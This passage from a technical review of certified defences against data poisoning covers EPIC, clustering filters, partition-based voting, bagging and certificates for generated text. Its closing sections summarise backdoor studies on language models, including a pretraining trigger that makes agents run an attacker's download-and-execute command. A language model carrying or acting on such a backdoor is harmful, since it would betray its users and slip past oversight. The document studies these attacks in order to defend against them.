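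This step has a gap, because two gradients of equal length can point in opposite directions. If dropping examples reversed the gradient, $\rho$ would be 0 and the theorem would imply that the loss falls steadily, even though it would rise. The subtraction also fails once $\|g\|$ is smaller than $\rho$, which can happen late in training.

Defining $\rho$ as the largest value of $\|g_S-g\|$, the distance between the two gradients, repairs both problems. A standard argument then gives

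$$L(\theta_{t+1})\;\le\;(1-\eta\mu)L(\theta_t)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\rho^2$$

and the second term of the bound becomes $\rho^2/(2\mu)$. With $\rho=0.5$ this is 1.25, the loss of a model that gives every correct label a probability of 29%. The repaired theorem still doesn't cover the experiments exactly, since they used random batches and lowered the learning rate twice during training.

### What the theorem leaves out

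Training without a filter gives $\rho=0$ and so the theorem's best possible bound, yet Gradient Matching succeeded on 45% of its targets in that setting. The theorem limits only the harm that EPIC itself does to training, so it does not guarantee any protection against poisoning.

It also doesn't limit test error. Yang and colleagues argue that similar training loss leads to similar generalisation, but this doesn't follow for a network that can memorise its data. The developer can also measure the training loss after training, without any theorem.

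A low average loss $L$ also does not show whether the network has learned the poison, because a few examples barely change the average. If 40 effective poisons among 50,000 examples each had a loss of 2.3, they would add less than 0.002 to $L$.

The security argument would have to rely on the observation that effective poisons become isolated, but that observation describes certain attacks on certain networks and isn't part of the theorem. The poisoning budget $k$ doesn't appear in the bound either, and $\rho$ can differ from one poisoned dataset to the next. A guarantee against every attack would need to cover training on all the datasets in $T_k(D)$, as the one by Sosnin and colleagues does for very small models.

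### When the PL* condition holds

The PL* condition rules out flat points above the minimum, such as $\theta=0$ for the function $(\theta^2-1)^2$, which illustrated the weakness of Sever's guarantee for non-convex losses. For this function, the condition holds with $\mu=2$ wherever $\theta$ is at least 0.5, even though the function isn't convex on that whole region. Gradient descent that stays in the region will reach the minimum.

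*Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) proves that sufficiently wide networks satisfy the condition around their random starting point. If the condition holds over a large enough region, that region contains parameters with zero training loss, so the network can fit every label it receives, including the poisoned ones. The assumption behind EPIC's theorem therefore implies that the network can memorise its training data, and this ability makes training loss a poor guide to test error.

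Liu and colleagues state that systems with fewer parameters than constraints never satisfy the condition. They add that even models with billions of parameters may have about as many constraints as parameters, because their training sets are so large. For these models, they propose a weaker condition that applies only while the loss is above some threshold.

Other work gives less reason to expect the condition to hold. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) proves that, for certain shallow networks, a closely related condition fails even very close to the best parameters. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) still assumes a layer-by-layer version of the condition. Yang and colleagues say only that the condition is likely to hold after the warm-up period.

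An attacker can also break the condition by submitting copies of clean photographs with different labels, because the loss is then positive even at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. Attacks that leave labels unchanged don't cause this problem, but a general poisoning budget also allows attacks that change them.

### EPIC in tests

In its inventors' experiments, EPIC cut the success rate of Gradient Matching to 1% but lowered accuracy by nearly five points. With fewer medoids, the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time and accuracy stayed at 92.50%, nearly as high as with spectral signatures, a defence that let 10% of attacks succeed. EPIC was weaker against the Sleeper Agent backdoor, which still worked on 11.55% of triggered images, down from 78.54%.

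Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows about the defence, but they only discussed such attacks and did not build one. Effective poisons would have to form clusters in gradient space to survive EPIC. They argued that crafting poisons whose gradients stay similar throughout training would take a prohibitive amount of computing and might weaken the attack. They left open whether choosing the starting photographs carefully could produce clusters with less computing.

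An attacker who can upload new files could, in principle, evade EPIC more easily by uploading the same poisoned image twice. The two copies have identical gradients, so if one becomes a medoid, the other joins its cluster and EPIC keeps both. The attackers in EPIC's experiments could only alter existing photographs.

Three later papers that proposed rival defences also tested EPIC: *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024), *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) and *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026). Besides Gradient Matching, they tested it against Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target photograph with poisons in feature space, and Narcissus, a backdoor attack that leaves labels unchanged. In the table, fine-tuning means retraining all the layers of an existing network, and the arrows show the change when the developer adds EPIC.

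| Tested by | Attack and setting | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gradient Matching, from scratch | 45% → 1% | 94.95% → 90.26% |
| Branch and colleagues | Gradient Matching, from scratch | 44% → 10% | 94.84% → 85.14% |
| Han and colleagues | Gradient Matching, from scratch | 75% → 10% | 94.87% → 87.87% |
| Branch and colleagues | Narcissus | 44% → 27% | 94.89% → 82.20% |
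| Yang and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 80% → 0% | 92.24% → 92.38% |
| Branch and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, fine-tuning | 46% → 42% | 89.84% → 81.95% |
| Yang and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet | 40% → 0% | 61.80% → 57.50% |
| Han and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope, Tiny ImageNet | 30% → 30% | 61.53% → 55.69% |

When other researchers tested EPIC, it still reduced the success of Gradient Matching, but it lowered accuracy more and sometimes failed to stop Bullseye Polytope. Some of these comparisons are small, and the two Tiny ImageNet tests used 10 and 20 poisoned datasets. Branch and colleagues also cite an unrelated system named EPIC as their source, although their description fits the filter.

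When Han and colleagues trained networks from scratch on data poisoned by Gradient Matching, EPIC discarded about 39% to 40% of CIFAR-10 but removed fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons on average. Discarding the same number of images at random would have removed nearly 200.

This could still fit the theory behind EPIC, because the poisons it caught might have been the effective ones. But the counts don't separate effective poisons from ineffective ones. Removing so much data may also have weakened the attack in some other way, and it leaves little reason to expect $\rho$ to be small. The cause of the lost accuracy is less clear, since their own filter also ended up at about 90% accuracy in this test after removing less than 2% of the data.

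Removing training data lowers accuracy more when there is little of it. De Gaspari and colleagues studied transfer learning with only 500 training photographs, 14% of them poisoned. EPIC stopped every attack but lowered accuracy from about 89% to 70–74% at its milder settings. At the strongest setting, with the optimiser used in the original EPIC paper, accuracy fell to about 16%. They attribute the difference from the original results to that paper's use of all 50,000 photographs, which the pretrained network had already seen.

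### Poison that doesn't help with clean data

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) gives a stronger guarantee but needs a stronger assumption, that training on poisoned examples never helps a model classify clean ones, and vice versa.

Let $e(A)$ be the expected error on a set $A$ after training on a random half of it. Jin and colleagues call this the self-expansion error, and also allow fractions other than half. Let $e(A\mid B)$ be the expected error on $A$ after training on a random half of $A$ and $B$ combined. The sets are incompatible if adding either to the training data doesn't reduce the error on the other, that is, if $e(A\mid B)\ge e(A)$ and $e(B\mid A)\ge e(B)$.

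Now let $A$ be any group of clean examples and $B$ any group of poisoned ones. The error on the mixture is the weighted average of the errors on its two parts, so

$$e(A\cup B)=\frac{|A|\,e(A\mid B)+|B|\,e(B\mid A)}{|A|+|B|}\;\ge\;\min\{e(A),\,e(B)\}$$

For example, if 60 clean examples have an error of 5% by themselves and 40 poisoned ones have an error of 3%, the mixture has an error of at least 4.2%, which is higher than that of the poisoned group alone. In general, if every clean group is incompatible with every poisoned group, the smallest subset with the lowest possible error must be entirely clean or entirely poisoned. A developer could find that subset, set it aside and repeat until the whole dataset was sorted into pure groups.

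The developer identifies the clean groups by training a model on each group and having it vote on the others, with votes weighted by group size. This identifies every group correctly if most of the data is clean and a model trained on any clean group correctly classifies more than half of every other clean group but at most half of any poisoned group.

If all these conditions held, the developer could remove every poisoned example and train the final model only on clean data, so there would be no trigger or target to worry about. EPIC's theorem gives no comparable guarantee.

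Searching all subsets is impossible in practice, so Jin and colleagues use an approximation that trains on part of a candidate subset, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, and repeats with a gradually shrinking subset. They prove that a simplified version settles at a local optimum, which need not be pure. That version trains on the whole candidate subset each time, and they warn elsewhere that a deep network can then memorise the data.

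In tests on CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic-sign photographs, the approximation reduced attack success to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points. It was less reliable with more poison, meeting the 1% threshold in 50 of 55 scenarios when 5% of a class was poisoned, but in 36 of 55 when 20% was. When the triggers on CIFAR-10 were small images, such as a copyright sign, it met the threshold in only 12 of 24 scenarios.

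The guarantee's main weakness is that an attack need not satisfy its assumption. Jin and colleagues prove that one backdoor attack on a linear classifier satisfies it, but they don't prove this for every attack. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adding poison lowered accuracy on clean data overall. But with a backdoor attack that left labels unchanged, accuracy rose on clean images from the poisoned class. That rise is hard to reconcile with the assumption, which has to hold for every group of clean examples.

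Khaddaj and colleagues instead require the attacker's trigger to be the strongest feature in the data. Like incompatibility, this is a condition on how the attack works. Limiting the number of poisoned examples doesn't enforce either condition, so neither guarantee covers all of $T_k(D)$.

### Newer defences without such theorems

More recent defences have outperformed EPIC but have no comparable theorem. Branch and colleagues' PureVQ-GAN rebuilds each training image from a fixed stock of 512 learned patterns, which tends to erase the attacker's fine pixel changes. It stopped Gradient Matching and Bullseye Polytope completely and held Narcissus to a 1.64% success rate, with accuracy between 91% and 95%. JPEG compression did almost as well against all three attacks in the same comparison. Branch and colleagues explain why a limited stock of patterns should filter out poison but do not prove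 that no poison can get through.

SAGE, a defence by Han and colleagues, relies on experts to verify 20 clean CIFAR-10 images and two poisoned ones. It then removes training examples that resemble the poisoned images more than they resemble the clean ones. Against Gradient Matching, Bullseye Polytope and an older attack of the same kind, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and held attack success to 5% or less. Backdoors were harder to remove, and one still worked on 46% of triggered images. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the remaining poisons less similar to the verified ones, or more similar to the clean images.

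## Training models on separate parts of the data and taking a vote

Voting schemes assume nothing about what poison looks like or how it affects training. They limit how many votes each training example can influence. In Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi split the training set into shards, train a separate model on each, and output the label that most models choose.

A hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, determines which shard each example goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by the number of shards. With 50 shards, an image whose pixel values sum to 312,407 goes to shard 7.

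The rule that assigns each example to a shard must depend only on that example. If a developer assigned examples to shards in turn, an attacker could insert one at the front and shift every later example into a different shard. Training must also be reproducible, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seeds. A shard that the attacker has not touched then always produces the same model.

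### Why a large lead is safe

Inserting or deleting one example changes one shard, and so changes at most one vote. The worst case is that a model switches from the winning label to the runner-up. The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. After $k$ changes it has shrunk by at most $2k$. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winner $c$, the prediction therefore survives every attack within the budget whenever

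$$n_c - n_{c'} \;\ge\; 2k+1 \quad\text{for every other label } c'$$

Suppose 50 models cast 36 votes for "dog", 10 for "cat" and 4 for "deer". The lead is 26, which is enough for $k=12$ because $2\times12+1=25$. A thirteenth change could produce a tie at 23 votes each. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order of the labels, so if "dog" comes before "cat", the prediction is still "dog" and the radius is 13.

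Altering an example counts as two changes because the new version may hash to a different shard, so one alteration could change two models' votes. A radius of 12 therefore covers only six altered images.

Even a unanimous vote of 50 to 0 has a radius of only 24 (or 25 if ties favour the winner), which is about 0.05% of a training set of 50,000 examples. Using more shards raises the maximum radius, but each model then trains on fewer examples.

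The same rule applies to any set of labels that models can vote on. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends it to text that language models generate piece by piece.

### Any network, but only as part of a vote

The proof requires only that the models' training be reproducible. Their loss need not be convex, and they may memorise every example in their shard, including the poison. The difficulties that make the convex proofs fail don't arise, because this proof already assumes that the attacker fully controls every shard they touch.

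For the same reason, the certificate gives no guarantee for a single network trained on all the data. Such a network is equivalent to a vote with one shard, so its lead is one vote and its certified radius is zero.

With labelled test examples, we can use the certificates to bound the vote's error, but the vote is usually less accurate than a single network trained on all the data.

### What splitting the data costs

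Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes. The median radius in the table is the largest number of insertions and deletions at which at least half the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Shards | Examples per shard | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
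| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Voting corrects many individual mistakes. A model trained on about 20 handwritten digits is right only half the time, but 3,000 such models voting together are right 93% of the time. Harder tasks need more data per model. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into even 50 parts reduces accuracy to 70%, while undefended networks reached about 95% in tests by Yang and colleagues. Computing time is a smaller drawback, since training all 50 models takes about 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

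The shortage of data per model is less severe if the attacker can only flip labels. The images can then be trusted, so a network can learn features from all of them without labels, and every model can use those features. Only the labels have to be split. In this setting, Levine and Feizi reached 89.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, and a median radius of 392 label flips. Each flip affects only one vote, because they assign examples to shards by sorting the images without using the labels.

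Simply splitting the data can fail when labels are scarce. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify items in a network using each item's features and links. On the Cora-ML dataset, dividing the labels among 80 shards lowered accuracy from about 79% to 40%. With 281 shards, each model was trained on only four labels on average, too few to cover the seven classes.

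Their remedy is to generate more training data within each shard. A model trained on the shard's few labels predicts labels for other items, and a similar step predicts missing links. These additions depend only on the shard's own labels and links and on features that the attacker cannot change, so a poisoned label or link still affects only one vote.

### Getting larger certificates from the votes

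The basic certificate assumes that every vote the attacker captures reduces the lead by two. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, found a way to show that many attacks do less damage than that. They divide the data into small buckets and train each model on several of them, so the models' training sets overlap.

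For example, there might be 1,600 buckets and 1,600 models. Each bucket goes to 32 models, and each model receives 32 buckets. Each model still trains on a fiftieth of the data, and one poisoned example reaches a fiftieth of the models. But those 32 models rarely all vote for the winner. If 24 vote for the winner, 6 for the runner-up and 2 for a third label, an attacker who switches all 32 votes to the runner-up reduces the lead by $24\times2+2=50$ votes instead of 64. The certificate adds up the reductions from the $k$ most damaging buckets.

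The table compares the certified accuracy of the two methods. Finite aggregation used 32 times as many models as the plain vote, except on CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, where it used 16 times as many.

| Dataset | Shards in the plain vote | Budget | Plain vote | Finite aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 100 | 92.11% | 92.97% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.12% | 80.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.44% | 50.31% |
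| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 19.36% | 19.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 10 | 44.31% | 46.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 34.01% | 37.56% |
| GTSRB | 50 | 10 | 74.15% | 76.26% |
| GTSRB | 100 | 15 | 30.19% | 34.96% |

No tested setting gained more than five percentage points, and the number of shards matters more. On CIFAR-10, 50 shards give slightly better results than 250 against 10 changes to the training data, but much worse results against 20. A developer has to choose the number of shards before knowing how much poisoning to expect.

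*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher. In the example of 36, 10 and 4 votes, the basic method ignores how the four "deer" models rank "dog" and "cat", but the run-off counts it. If all four score "dog" higher, the result is 40 to 10 and the radius against "cat" rises from 12 to 14, whereas if they all score "cat" higher, the radius falls to 10.

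A run-off also lets the attacker lift two rivals above "dog" in the first round, or replace "cat" with a label that would do better in the second. The certificate has to assume the attack that needs the fewest changes to the training data. Even so, the run-off raised certified accuracy over the plain vote by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 3.14 on CIFAR-10 and 3.18 on GTSRB, with no additional training. Accuracy without an attack fell slightly.

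Rezaei and colleagues also trained 32 networks on each shard with different random seeds and averaged their scores. Combined with a run-off, this certified 47.61% of CIFAR-10 test images against 20 changes, compared with 19.93% for finite aggregation. The run-off accounts for little of the difference, since adding it to averaged networks gained at most 3.70 points on CIFAR-10. The size of the jump is puzzling, because the figure was only 27.47% with 16 networks per shard, and going from 16 to 32 barely changed the results on GTSRB. The 47.61% therefore needs independent confirmation.

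### Random samples instead of shards

Bagging is an older form of voting in which each model trains on its own random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) derived a certificate for it in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* and proved that no larger radius is possible without assumptions about how the models learn.

The main idea is that a small random sample will probably miss the poison. If an attacker alters 100 of 60,000 examples, a model trained on 100 random draws avoids all of them with probability

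$$\left(1-\frac{100}{60{,}000}\right)^{100}\approx 85\%$$

The attacker therefore influences only about 15% of the votes, and a lead of 31 percentage points is safe.

On MNIST, Jia and colleagues used bagging to certify 91.1% accuracy against 100 examples inserted, deleted or altered in any way. Deep Partition Aggregation counts each altered example as two changes, so the comparable figure is its certified accuracy against 200 changes, which is 86.45%. Bagging has an advantage against attackers who alter existing data. Deep Partition Aggregation did better when Wang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, treating insertions as the most realistic threat. It certified more than 46% of images against ten changes, compared with less than 40% for bagging.

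But bagging's certificate applies to an ideal vote over every possible sample. Developers can train only a limited number of models, often hundreds, so they estimate the ideal vote from those. Each certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, and the expected number of wrong certificates grows as the model makes more predictions.

Treating the trained models as the final voters removes this uncertainty, but one example may be in many of the samples and so could influence many votes. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 50 models trained on fixed random samples of CIFAR-10 and could not certify any predictions at a poisoning budget of five. Using hashes to limit how many samples each example could enter raised certified accuracy to 58.64%.

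### One attack on the whole test set

The figures above are pessimistic about availability attacks, which have to use one poisoned dataset for the whole test set.

Suppose five models classify three photographs with two possible labels, and each photograph gets three correct votes. Models 1, 2 and 3 are right about photograph A, models 3, 4 and 5 about B, and models 1, 2 and 4 about C. An attacker can flip any given prediction by capturing one of the models that was right about it, so certified accuracy at a budget of one is zero. But no single model is right about all three photographs, so at least one prediction stays correct whichever model the attacker captures.

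Chen and colleagues calculate the worst case for a whole test set by searching for the set of shards that, if poisoned, would change the largest number of correct predictions. This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Solving it exactly for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images is too slow, so they divide the images into groups and add up the worst cases. The bound remains valid because allowing the attacker to choose a different dataset for each group can only overstate the damage. With 50 shards and ten insertions or deletions, this method raises the guaranteed accuracy from 47.05% to 51.13%.

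This leads to a risk bound for a vote of deep networks. No set of ten insertions or deletions in the training data can raise the error on those test images above 48.87%. Replacing one test image changes the worst-case number of mistakes by at most one, so if the test images are a random sample, a standard inequality extends the result to new images, with a margin of about 1.2 points at 95% confidence. The error on new images under attack is therefore at most about 50%.

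This guarantee is much better than random guessing, which gives an error of 90% with ten classes. But ten examples are only 0.02% of the training set, and a vote among models trained on 50 shards has an error of about 30% even without an attack.

### Triggers at test time

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test input. When an input with a trigger arrives, the developer can still compute the voting certificate for that input, which shows that the poison did not affect the answer. But the trigger might cause even models trained on clean data to answer wrongly, as the tennis ball did in the experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues.

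Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, therefore check each shard model for weakness to triggers. They use an existing method for test-time certification, which tries to prove that no permitted change to the input can alter a given model's output. A model abstains if the proof fails. The attacker might control every abstaining model, so the certificate counts all abstentions as votes for the runner-up:

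$$k \;=\; \left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the certified votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $N_3$ is the number of abstentions. The term $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. If the result is negative, the method gives no certificate.

In the example with 36 and 10 votes, suppose the proof fails for six of the winner's models and two of the runner-up's. Then $N_1=30$, $N_2=8$ and $N_3=8$, and the radius falls from 12 to 6. In return, the certificate covers every permitted trigger as well as every change to the training data within the budget. The developer still has to specify the permitted triggers in advance, for instance as changes to a limited number of input features.

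Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on EMBER, a malware dataset with 600,000 training examples. The attack alters a few features of harmless programs in the training data, then makes the same changes to malware so that it looks harmless. PECAN reduced the attack's success rate from 66.37% to 1.18%. For image tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used fully connected networks with only four layers, because the proof method fails more often for deeper and more complex networks. Votes among modern image networks would therefore include many more abstentions.

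### How near voting comes to the best possible

The small radii on CIFAR-10 might reflect a weakness of voting or a limit on every defence. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if even the best learner needs $n$ clean examples to classify an input correctly, no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones.

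More precisely, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts an input's most likely label with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for any learner trained on $N$ examples, an attacker can reduce the probability of that label to chance by changing at most $C\,N/n$ examples on average, where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The attacker knows the clean distribution and can insert or delete examples. The conjecture covers only learners that depend on their data in a sensible way, because a learner that always outputs "dog" needs no examples and poisoning cannot affect it.

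Wang and colleagues analysed three kinds of task:

- In the hardest, there are $m$ equally common inputs with unrelated labels. A learner needs about $m$ examples to see a given input, and an attacker can defeat it by changing the roughly $N/m$ copies of that input.
- In the easiest, the inputs already form $K$ separate groups, and the learner only has to name each group. Learning takes about $K$ examples, and poisoning takes about $N/K$.
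- In the remaining task, each of $K$ classes is a bell-shaped cloud of points. Learning takes at least about $K/\Delta$ examples, and poisoning takes about $N\Delta/K$, where $\Delta$ measures how much closer the input is to its own class than to the next.

The results for Gaussian data do not quite prove the conjecture, because they give only a lower bound on $n$. If learning takes more examples than that bound, $N/n$ is smaller than the number of changes used in the attack.

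This can happen when labels are noisy. Suppose one input is labelled "dog" 51% of the time and "cat" 49% of the time. A learner needs about 1,100 examples to identify the more common label with 75% probability. With a million examples, $N/n$ is about 900, but an attacker has to relabel roughly 10,000 examples to reverse the majority. If the split is 50.1% to 49.9%, $N/n$ is about 9 and the attacker has to relabel about 1,000. The ratio of relabelled examples to $N/n$ rises from about 11 to more than 100, and it keeps growing as the split becomes more even, so no single constant $C$ works for every task. The conjecture is more plausible when labels have little noise.

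If the conjecture holds for a task, voting is close to optimal for it. Suppose each shard contains $n$ examples, so there are $N/n$ models, and the winner leads by a fixed share $\lambda$ of the votes. The radius is then about

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{N}{n}$$

This matches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor. In the CIFAR-10 example with 36 and 10 votes, $\lambda=0.52$ and $N/n=50$, which again gives 13. The conjecture still allows a defence that tolerates several times as much poison, which can matter in practice.

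The conjecture also suggests that the best way to strengthen a vote is to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the shard models on more varied versions of each image, such as shifted or recoloured copies. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the developer could use twice as many shards. For similar certified accuracy, the number of changes the vote could tolerate roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB.

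### Looking inside the shard models

All these certificates assume that one poisoned example is enough to control a model's vote, although the vote of a model trained on 1,000 examples may be much harder to change. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead compute how many training labels an attacker must flip to make each shard model choose each wrong label. They then find the combination of changed votes that alters the outcome with the fewest flips.

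If every model in the earlier 36 to 10 vote needs at least five flips before its vote changes, overturning the result means changing the votes of at least 13 models, which takes at least 65 flips. The radius therefore rises from 12 to 64. To find the combination of models that takes the fewest flips without trying every pattern of votes, Mohgaonkar and colleagues reduce the task to a version of the knapsack problem that a computer can solve quickly.

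The new method weakens the case for using many shards. With ten shards, the ordinary certificate cannot exceed five flips. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the new method certified half of the correctly classified images against at least 219 flips with ten shards and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figure was 356 flips with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200. More shards sometimes helped when the developer restrained the models less during training.

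Splitting the data may be unnecessary. A single CIFAR-10 model trained on all the labels still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas an ordinary vote with 1,000 shards cannot certify anything beyond 500. In several other comparisons, a single model had higher certified accuracy than a vote of models of the same type.

These results cover only label flips, and the calculations are exact only for infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods, a simpler type of model. The CIFAR-10 models were also much simpler than ordinary deep networks, with one hidden layer and no non-linear step. Their inputs were features that an existing network had learned from the unlabelled images. For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used the looser parameter bounds developed by Sosnin and colleagues, which still improved the certificates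 when the number of shards was small or moderate.

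## Voting guarantees for language models

The voting schemes covered so far choose one label from a short list. A language model instead writes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing each from a vocabulary of up to hundreds of thousands. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage.

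### How much poison a language model needs

Early work measured poison as a share of the pretraining data. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, which tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of four attacks to survive fine-tuning. If attackers always needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

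Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others about 10 or 40. Souly and colleagues added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document contained the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

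The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, described the pretraining backdoors as simple and their effects as low-stakes.

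More dangerous behaviour seems to require more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked models that operate a computer by typing commands. The attacker wants the model to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned the models on clean data in three stages. The most effective poison stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command, for instance in a note about a routine software fix.

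One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker must place where the model will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The table gives average success rates after all the fine-tuning.

| Parameters | File path, one answer | File path, any of 32 | Rare string, one answer | Rare string, any of 32 |
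|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The paper's headline success rate of 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the command. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because the trigger appears many times while a model is in use, and the attacker needs only one success. A single answer contained the command about half the time. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command, and they did as well on ordinary tasks as models trained on unpoisoned data.

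Hu and colleagues tried this attack with 250 poisoned documents in five settings, and it failed in all of them. With 2,500 documents, it succeeded on at most 1.4% of prompts in the main test, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. The 0.1% in the table corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents.

Certificates for generated text deal with an easier case, in which the attacker poisons only the fine-tuning data and the prompt contains no trigger.

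### From labels to text

Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, applies Deep Partition Aggregation to the fine-tuning data. Each voting model is a copy of the same pretrained model, fine-tuned on its own shard of that data.

The basic proof would still be valid if each complete answer were treated as a label, but it would be useless. The models in the experiment by Hu and colleagues have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens, which allows about $4\times10^{103}$ different 20-token answers. Twenty models would often write 20 slightly different answers, so each answer would get one vote and none would have a lead.

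Voting on each token separately creates another problem, because each token depends on the ones before it. If one model has started with "Sorry" and another with "Sure", their votes on the second token continue different sentences. The models therefore vote on the first token, and all continue from the winner.

A changed answer may also be harmless. Poison that turns "Sorry, I can't help" into "I can't help with that" has done no damage. Ghitu and Wicker therefore define two properties. Write $F_D(x)$ for the text that the vote produces from prompt $x$ after fine-tuning on $D$, and $t$ for a particular harmful output. Then

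$$\text{stability:}\quad F_{D'}(x)=F_D(x)\qquad\qquad \text{validity:}\quad F_{D'}(x)\neq t$$

for every $D'\in T_k(D)$. Stability is a pointwise certificate for text. Validity allows the output to change as long as it does not become $t$, but the developer has to specify $t$ in advance. A proof that the attacker cannot induce "Sure" leaves open whether they can induce "Certainly".

### Counting the votes an attacker has to move

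Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of the reply to a harmful request. "Sorry" gets 9 votes, "I" gets 7, "As" gets 3 and "Sure" gets 1. Only "Sure" leads to a harmful answer. Two changes to the training data could make "I" win, so the stability radius is at most 1.

Making "Sure" win takes more. Moving five votes from "Sorry" to "Sure" would put "Sure" ahead of "Sorry" by 6 to 4, but "I" would win with 7. The cheapest attack takes each vote from whichever token is currently in the lead:

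| Votes moved | "Sorry" | "I" | "As" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

If "Sure" loses ties, the validity radius is 5.

The general calculation follows the same steps. At some point the attacker has brought the $s$ leading tokens down to a common level $V$ and raised the target to $\Phi$ votes, and the next stage will put the target in front. The votes then meet at about

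$$\mu=\Phi+\left\lfloor\frac{(V-\Phi+1)\,s}{s+1}\right\rfloor$$

In the example, $\Phi=3$, $V=7$ and $s=2$ after two moves, so $\mu=6$. The target started with one vote, so the attacker has moved five.

The paper's theorem gives $\mu$ as the radius, which is correct only if the target starts with no votes. When two answers have 300 and 200 votes, $\mu$ is 250, but changing 51 votes is enough to reverse the result. Subtracting the target's initial votes from $\mu$ corrects the formula.

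### Phrases and conversations

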